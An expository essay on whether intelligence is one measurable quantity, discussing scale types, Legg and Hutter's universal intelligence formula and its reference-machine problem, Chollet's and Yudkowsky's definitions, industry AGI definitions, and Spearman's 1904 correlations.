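# Whether a single notion of intelligence can capture human capacities

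## What is being asked when we ask whether intelligence is one thing

Intelligence usually means the abilities that a person, an animal or a machine uses to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, mostly with batteries of short tasks whose results they combine into one score. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually define it as success at goals or tasks, and many speak of it as an amount that machines can have more of. Two of the field's best-known terms depend on this usage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks and which people. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

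Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "linear model" for the view behind these terms, that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They reject this model, as do some psychologists, religious thinkers and other philosophers. Some of these critics hold that human intelligence includes capacities, such as living with others, that no task score measures.

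Researchers do not agree on a definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Anne Anastasi called intelligence a combination of several functions that a particular culture requires for survival and advancement, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen called it a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Ten of the 18 AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with a handful of the 35 psychologists. Legg and Hutter still thought the definitions were more similar than they look, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They acknowledged that no definition is objectively the correct one.

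### Five questions

Suppose everyone accepted Legg and Hutter's sentence. Most of the dispute would carry on, because "is intelligence one thing?" runs together at least five questions:

1. Does the word have one meaning?
2. Is there one scale that ranks all minds?
3. Does one underlying cause produce the ranking?
4. Can that thing increase without limit?
5. Does it cover what matters in human ability?

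People can agree on what intelligence means and still disagree about whether it can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. They conclude from this definition that no single scale exists, because there are too many goals and environments and nothing settles how much each should count. Even where a ranking is possible, it does not need a single cause. A decathlon's points table ranks athletes without implying that one underlying ability explains their results in all ten events. If a single cause does exist, it might still have an upper limit. And a quantity could have an agreed meaning, a single scale, a single cause and no upper limit, yet leave out much that people value in one another. Cyril Burt, another psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection,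 defined intelligence as intellectual and "not emotional or moral", so even a perfect measure of what he meant would omit those sides of a person.

### What kind of number

Speaking of more or less intelligence implies measurement, and there are several kinds of measurement. The standard account is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether sensation could be measured and failed to agree. The paper classifies scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

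An ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order gives an equally good scale. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. According to the newsletter Notes from the Circus, the step from topaz up to corundum roughly doubles the hardness, and the next step, from corundum to diamond, roughly quadruples it.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Celsius temperatures, for example, are converted to Fahrenheit by an equation of the form *x′ = ax + b*. This does not preserve ratios, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10 degrees, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and the only change allowed is multiplication by a constant. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches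 is therefore also twice as long in centimetres.

The questions of meaning and coverage are both about what counts as intelligence, so neither requires a scale. Ranking all minds requires an ordinal scale, with the strong condition that any two minds can be compared on it.

Whether human capacities share a common cause is a question about mechanism, which no scale can establish, not even a ratio scale. But the usual evidence for a common cause is correlation among test scores, and Stevens listed correlation coefficients among the statistics that strictly require an interval scale. He conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by computing them on ordinal scores, and asked only for caution about the conclusions.

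Claims about growth require the most of a measurement scale. On an ordinal scale, we can say that a better system always follows, but not whether the gains are shrinking to nothing. If we replace each score *x* with *x/(x + 1)*, scores of 1, 9 and 99 become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, in the same order but on a scale that never reaches 1. "Without limit" therefore has a fixed meaning only on an interval scale or a stronger one, and "twice as intelligent" only on a ratio scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes a linear ordering on its vertical axis. The curve presupposes more than an ordering, because relabelling an ordinal axis can turn it into a straight line or a plateau. Notes from the Circus makes a similar complaint about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources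 used to train and run it. His formula has a definite meaning only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

Stevens classed intelligence scores as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because human attributes usually exist in a degree that is large compared with the variation among people, much like everyday temperatures. This reasoning is fair for comparing people with one another, but weaker when the comparison includes insects, or machines that began with next to no ability.

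Statisticians have objected to the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. That is a good reason not to let the scheme dictate the choice of statistical method, but "twice as intelligent" is still meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

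### Three systems and two tasks

A small example shows how a ranking of minds can fail. Systems P, Q and R each attempt two tasks, with these results:

| System | First task | Second task | Average, equal weights | Average, first task counts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| R | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

P does better than Q at both tasks, so P ranks higher on any weighting. P also ranks above R when the tasks count equally, but the two tie when the first task counts for 80% of the total, and R ranks higher when it counts for 90%. Q and R tie when the first task counts for 40%, with Q ahead below that weight and R ahead above it.

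The last two columns show composite scores, single numbers made by weighting and combining several results. A composite always gives a complete ranking. The separate results give only a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked because each member is better in a different respect. On those results, P ranks above Q, but R ranks neither above nor below either of them.

Equal weights are not neutral either. If the task scores are only ordinal, we can relabel R's 9 on the first task as 14, since it is still the highest score there. R's equal-weight average then rises to 8.5, and R overtakes P. P stays ahead of Q under any relabelling that keeps the scores on each task in the same order.

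Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against the linear model applies the same reasoning to a vast number of tasks. They write that if one formula rates a system's general intelligence at 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. They expect AI systems to have uneven profiles like R's, but more extreme, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others.

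A defender of the single scale has several replies. An employer filling a particular job has a reason to prefer some weights to others, although the resulting number then measures fitness for that job. A theory might supply the weights, as Legg and Hutter try to do with their formal measure of universal intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments. The problem might also hardly arise in practice. If minds that are good at one task are nearly always good at the others, pairs like P and R are rare and most reasonable weightings agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say that a single scale throws away a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The strength of the correlations has to be measured separately for people and for machines.

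### Defining intelligence by a test

Another way to get a number is to let the test define intelligence. An operational definition defines something by how we measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the doctrine to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

Psychology had a famous example four years earlier, in 1923, when *The New Republic* published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* by the psychologist Edwin Boring. The journalist Walter Lippmann had been attacking the new intelligence tests in the same magazine, and in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) he warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake such a test for a foot rule or a pair of scales. Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a restriction, though people often repeat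 it as a boast or a joke. He called the definition narrow, a starting point until observation allowed a wider one, and regretted that psychologists had not picked a technical term, because the ordinary word means so much more.

Boring then gave answers that do not follow from his definition. Because scores on different tests correlate, he inferred a "common factor" in all of them, so he answered yes to the question of cause. He compared the factor to power in physics, which each special ability uses in its own way, as a machine does. On growth his answer was close to no, at least for people, because he concluded from retesting that the factor stops developing in adolescence, at about fourteen on average. He also denied that it covers what matters, since the wartime army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests and whose value nobody doubted.

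Defining intelligence by a test becomes awkward once machines can take the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that current language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. By Boring's definition, that is enough to make them more intelligent than the average person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such scores at best correlate with some broader capacity in humans, which doesn't justify assuming the same correlation in another kind of system.

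In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) similarly replaced the question "can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He thought that settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

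Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail his imitation game. A man posing as a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. A machine's failure therefore shows little about whether it thinks, although success counts in its favour.

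The game also produces a number, the rate at which interrogators guess wrong. That rate has a true zero, and one machine's rate can be double another's, but it doesn't follow that the machine has double the intelligence. Michell (1997) argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* that psychologists who claim to measure an attribute must do two separate things: show that it is quantitative and build a procedure that assigns it numbers. He charged that they had adopted a definition of measurement that draws attention away from the first. Modern test theory partly answers this charge, since its statistical models can fail to fit the data. But how well a model fits bears on the assumption that the attribute is quantitative only in combination with the model's other assumptions.

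### Realists and pluralists

Few AI researchers argue about scale types. Their views on whether intelligence is one thing show up in how they work, according to Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Intelligence realism, as they define it, is the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity on which one can compare all systems. Realists believe that one computational process makes up intelligence wherever it occurs, that science can discover it, and that systems rank by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence is many capacities, tied to contexts, with no common measure. Oldenburg and colleagues offer a table of signs by which to place a researcher, here in condensed form:

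| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of intelligence | One capacity | Diverse, with common principles | Many capacities, no common measure |
| Benchmarks | One total across domains | Scores by domain, plus an overall ranking | Separate tests, no total |
| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at task T" | A category error |
| Gains from scale | Approach to AGI | Progress with gaps | Tuning to particular benchmarks |
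| Failures | Engineering problems | Some architectural, some fundamental | Differences in kind |
| AI risk | AGI | Existential and near-term | Near-term, specific to contexts |
| Preferred design | General-purpose models | Modular systems | Specialised models |
| Success | Competence across domains | Task skill with some transfer | Insight into particular phenomena |

Some rows are better evidence than others. Refusing to total scores suggests a belief about intelligence. But a preference for general-purpose models may only reflect cost, and someone can worry most about near-term harm while firmly believing in a single scale.

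Oldenburg and colleagues' main illustration is the scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as models get larger and train on more data. A realist takes steady improvement across many tasks as evidence of convergence on a universal capacity, while a pluralist takes it to show that developers have succeeded in optimising for their own benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who saw OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, with a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She repeated the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's quip that such claims are like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. The pairing is looser than they make it sound, because Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out and so was not responding to the same results. They also describe disagreements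 of this sort as philosophical rather than empirical, which seems too strong. If developers have merely tuned models to benchmarks, gains on those benchmarks should do little for tasks that nobody tuned for, and researchers can test whether that is so.

Oldenburg and colleagues present the two views as ends of a spectrum. A researcher may believe in one universal process and still test each domain separately, because no universal measure is practical yet. They add that their "realism" combines two separable beliefs, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Someone who thinks there are several real intelligences holds only the first.

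Realists and pluralists disagree most directly about whether different creatures ever face the same problem. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that suits featureless ground and would fail in a forest. A realist sees ants and people as solving one abstract problem, path planning, by different means. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is the observer's description, and that each creature has its own problem, set by its body and surroundings. This objection is more fundamental than any raised by the example of P, Q and R, where all three systems attempted the same two tasks and P could at least be ranked above Q. It is easier to defend for ants and people than for a language model and a student who take the same exam, but pluralists raise it there too, asking whether a model that prints the right sum has done arithmetic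 in the student's sense.

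## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

Defining intelligence as success at goals can leave open whether a language model does arithmetic the way a student does. The definition considers only the results and the range of problems they cover. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) presents an equation based on this idea, meant to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and this kind of ranking is of little use for machines, because some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and new technology keeps changing the comparison group.

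The definition also needs no theory of consciousness. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects what an agent can do, in which case their measure already includes it, because it covers performance in every well-defined situation. They say the same about emotion, creativity and free will, and add that they are not denying that such things exist. They even accept that the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which only looks up prepared answers in an impossibly large table, would count as intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of problems. Many people will find that hard to accept. But for someone who wants to know what a machine could bring about, measuring its ability comes before explaining how it works.

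### The formula term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in two coin tosses and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. An agent that keeps track of the results can do better than that if the coins are biased. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or a simple program. They think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format.

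An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. This includes random ones like the coin game, since a program can give the odds even though nobody can foretell the toss.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over all time. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The usual way to keep an endless sum finite is to discount later rewards, but that requires choosing a discount rate, and they wanted one definition instead of a family of definitions that weight later rewards differently.

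K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that needs 50 bits more than another gets about a quadrillionth of the weight.

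This measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation ranks above Deep Blue. A program that also looks one step ahead ranks higher still, since it will climb a playground slide to get a reward that comes only on the way down.

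People use much of their skill in complicated environments, which count for very little under this weighting, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person has much more universal intelligence than some machine-learning algorithms. Intelligence has an upper limit on this definition, because no agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

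### Why nobody can calculate it

Suppose someone finds a 200-bit program for an environment. To show that K is exactly 200, they would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. We can therefore lower an estimate of K whenever we find a shorter program, but we can't in general know that no shorter one exists. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

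Legg and Hutter accept this and separate the definition from any test of it. They compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes some fixed set of tests, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, which takes the opposite approach to Boring's. But because no test fully captures the definition, any figure for the universal intelligence of a person or a language model is an estimate with an unknown error.

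Researchers who need a number use a finite measure instead. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, calls the measure with the infinite sum "practically uncomputable" and replaces the sum with a list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. The result is an ordinary composite score. It is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped a theory would determine.

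### Why simple environments count for more

Giving every environment the same weight is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. Even on a finite set, equal weighting would leave no differences in intelligence to measure. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no-free-lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises them as showing that all search algorithms that satisfy certain conditions perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible search problems.

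A program is given three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are sixteen possible four-digit sequences, two for each opening, so any prediction rule is right in exactly eight of them. A program that predicts 0 after 000 does no better across all sixteen than one that predicts 1.

Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply, because they assume equal weights and 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight. Once 0000 has more weight than 0001, the program that continues the pattern scores higher. They justify preferring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits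 the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems absurd for any real situation, because the world has structure that a learner can exploit. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) presents Kolmogorov complexity as the most fundamental way to make Occam's razor exact. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula, though it supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

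The theorems show that nobody can be good at learning in general without assuming something about what the world is like, but they do not refute general intelligence. Legg and Hutter assume simplicity. The fact that learning works at all is good evidence that the world has structure. It is weaker evidence that short programs capture that structure, and it does not determine which language the programs should be written in.

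### The choice of reference machine

The language matters because a program's length depends on what the language has built in. A tune that would take a page to describe in ordinary prose can fit on one line of musical notation. Suppose agents A and B face only two environments, whose complexities are 1 and 3 bits in one language and 3 and 1 bits in another.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with K = 1 and 3 | Score with K = 3 and 1 |
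|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

A 1-bit environment has a weight of 1/2, and a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8. In the first language, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475, nearly twice as much as B. In the second language, the weights are swapped and B scores about twice as much as A. Both agents' unweighted scores total 1.1, so the choice of language alone determines which agent ranks higher.

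Complexity theorists usually ignore the choice of reference machine because changing it alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few bits hardly matter when K is in the millions. In Υ, however, K is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a two-bit change alters a weight by a factor of four, which is enough for the example. Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

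Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly AIXI can perform with a poorly chosen reference machine. They start with any computable pattern of behaviour, however foolish, and design an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the pattern but never gives reward again after the first departure. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description. An AIXI built on that machine starts out believing that any departure will probably be ruinous. It follows the pattern as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so, and it never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to depart from the pattern to find out. Scored on an ordinary machine, such an AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

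An agent's score can be changed just as easily by adjusting the measure and leaving the agent as it is. Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that make a different first move score close to 1. The weights depend on the choice of reference machine, and for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

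Prediction is much less vulnerable to an unlucky choice of machine. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so an unlucky choice adds only a limited number of mistakes, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of what it did. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that compression and prediction work for any choice of machine, but that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

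Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another across all computable environments the way P beat Q at both tasks in the example of P, Q and R. If one agent earns more than another in some environment, the two must act differently at some point, and another environment always exists that rewards the second agent's choice at that point and punishes the first's. The partial order therefore ranks no agent above any other, and every ranking that Υ gives comes from its weights.

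Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, and the proofs do not show that switching between two sensible machines would much change how a human compares with a fly. But it is hard to define a sensible machine. We could require that it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. But if the "tiny amount" in the rigged AIXI is a thousandth, its machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, so this requirement may not exclude it. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier tried to rank machines by how easily each imitates the rest, but this failed because the procedure never produces a stable ranking.

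Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's score is "entirely subjective", though they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Their conclusion about the score seems right, and it considerably weakens the case for a single scale. Legg and Hutter have a complete ranking of all agents for each reference machine, but so far there is no accepted reason to prefer one machine. Oldenburg and colleagues note that, whichever machine is chosen, anyone who weights environments and adds up the results already assumes that success in one can be compared with success in another.

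### A test that uses language models as the reference machine

The same difficulty appears, in a milder form, in a recent practical test. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces K with a computable variant devised by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The reference machines are small language models, and the programs are English phrases. Test-takers see the start of a sequence and must continue it. An item's difficulty is the fewest bits needed to encode a hint, such as "chemical elements", that lets the reference model continue the sequence itself, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (word pieces) it uses to do so. By design, the measure relies on the model's knowledge of human culture, so "the kings and queens of England" is a short program for a model trained on English history.

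Hernández-Orallo's pipeline produced 151 items, of which 51 passed all the checks with the language model Qwen3-14B as the reference. He gave these 51 to twelve language models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. These results give some support to the idea that a theory can supply a scale. He also claims that the bits form a ratio scale, which would make "twice as able" meaningful, but he says he has only partly dealt with the dependence on the reference machine.

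He repeated the exercise with two other reference models, and the best models stayed far ahead of the worst. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed places. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Haiku's fitted success rate drops to two-thirds at 69 bits and Flash-Lite's at 59. With the reasoning version of Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, Haiku's drops to that level at 59 bits and Flash-Lite's at 71. Each reference model certified its own set of items, 51 for one and 38 for the other, so some or all of the switch may be noise. Still, we would expect this pattern if the choice of reference machine can reorder agents that are close together but not those that are far apart. The test also covers only sequences, so its scale applies to one kind of reasoning.

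### Efficiency and prediction

Other writers have also sought a single definition but changed what it measures. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) that intelligence is what the title describes. To measure optimisation, he ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and calculates what fraction are at least as good as the one it achieved. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. "Efficient" means that we measure this relative to the resources the agent used. "Cross-domain" excludes bees and beavers, which are very good at building hives and dams but can't learn to build each other's structures, as a human engineer could.

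Legg and Hutter had already rejected efficiency as part of the definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The example is persuasive about brain size but less so about time, since we tend to think better of someone who solves a problem in a minute than of someone who needs a year. Yudkowsky's count also depends on how finely we divide the possible outcomes, and that choice is much like the choice of a reference machine.

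In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks.

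Priors are anything a system has before it starts learning that helps with the task. Examples are a chess program's library of openings and an infant's expectation that objects do not vanish. Experience is the useful information the system picks up in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. If the simplest program that handles the training cases also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and passing the test is no evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines all three in terms of the lengths of shortest programs. Roughly, he multiplies the skill reached by the generalisation difficulty, divides by priors plus experience, and averages over the tasks.

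Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both have priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A language model trained on much of the internet may be highly skilled and still score poorly on this measure. Universal intelligence also partly reflects learning speed, since a slow learner misses rewards while learning, but it doesn't lower a system's score for knowledge that a designer has built in.

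Chollet rejects the aim of covering all computable environments, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, and holds that human intelligence is general only over the kinds of problem that people meet. He concludes that a fair comparison between people and machines should allow both the same priors. He listed a few that people have early in life, including objects, goal-directed agents, counting and elementary geometry, and wrote the grid puzzles of his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to require no others. Hernández-Orallo objects that the resulting tests don't use Chollet's formalism, because people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. The criticism is fair, though nobody could have calculated Chollet's formula, because it depends on shortest programs.

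Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also of Google, treats prediction as the common core of intelligence in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). On his account, living things stay alive by predicting their own future and acting to influence it, and a language model that predicts the next word does the same sort of thing. To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever arithmetic, geography or psychology the text depends on. He also sees intelligence as social from the start, because creatures have to predict one another's behaviour, and minds that do so can combine into larger ones.

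Defining intelligence as prediction has the technical advantage that the choice of reference machine has only a limited effect on the results. But Legg and Hutter objected to purely predictive tests because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Agüera y Arcas avoids this objection by including influence in his account, but this brings back the difficulties about action. A predictor also needs to know what to predict, since someone who could forecast every ripple in a puddle but never noticed the traffic would not seem very intelligent.

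### What companies mean by AGI

AI companies use less ambitious definitions. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the labour market determines which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Performance on such tasks is measurable in principle, and it matters to investors and employees. But the definition leaves out a parent's unpaid care for a child, and the weights shift as technology advances. People were once paid to do arithmetic, but that work lost nearly all its economic value when machines became good at it. Valuing tasks at today's wages will therefore give a different result from using 2018 wages.

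Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. At each level a system may be narrow, like a chess program, or general.

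Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version in *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and identify this with the "competent" level. But that level means matching the median skilled adult, which is much harder on tasks the median adult cannot do, such as translating Finnish or reading an X-ray. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

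They set a much higher bar for superintelligence (ASI) than Bostrom does, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while the machine does better in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with unlimited tools could in principle build a superintelligence first and let it do the work.

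A system could easily meet one of the OpenAI and DeepMind definitions but not the other. A system with no body might match people at most cognitive tasks and still fall short on economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Another system could do most paid work but fail at many things that nobody pays for. Other proposed standards include a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a system's scores across a range of human cognitive abilities.

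Genewein and colleagues take the idea of a continuum from Legg and Hutter's score, which they say they do not use literally. On this continuum, AGI and superintelligence are far enough apart that exact thresholds do not matter. They also suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". That restriction is sensible and would exclude most of the environments in which Leike and Hutter's agents do badly. It would also lose many of AIXI's guarantees if applied strictly, and the scale would then rank systems by how useful they are to us.

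### Where the goals come from

Each of these definitions either relies on someone other than the agent to decide what counts as success or uses the agent's preferences as they stand. Yudkowsky's uses the agent's own preferences, whatever they are. Chollet's needs a range of tasks and a weight for each, OpenAI's relies on the market, and DeepMind's relies on human interests. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment because, if the agent controlled its own rewards, the perfect agent would award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world to decide what deserves a reward, but for their purposes they treat that system as part of the environment.

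This is a reasonable simplification for comparing algorithms, but it means an agent can lose points by considering whether its goal is worth pursuing. In the coin game, a player who stops after an hour because there are better ways to spend an afternoon earns less than one who keeps guessing, and so counts as less successful there. Those who hold that judging goals is part of intelligence would say the player who stopped may have been the more intelligent of the two.

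## The general factor in human test scores

Legg and Hutter needed a theory to weight their environments because an agent that succeeds in one may not succeed in another. By contrast, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as defining words and copying a pattern with coloured blocks. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold, and it is the main evidence that a single scale might suit people.

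### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported experiments on 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He measured how finely they could tell apart tones, weights or shades, and compared the results with examination ranks and teachers' impressions. In the village he also asked the oldest pupil to rank her schoolmates for sharpness and common sense out of school.

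At the preparatory school he found these correlations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

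All fifteen correlations are positive. They also shrink fairly steadily from the top left to the bottom right, as we would expect if every subject depended on one shared ability, Classics most and music least. Spearman concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The phrase "or group of Functions" makes his conclusion compatible with most of the theories that later competed with his own.

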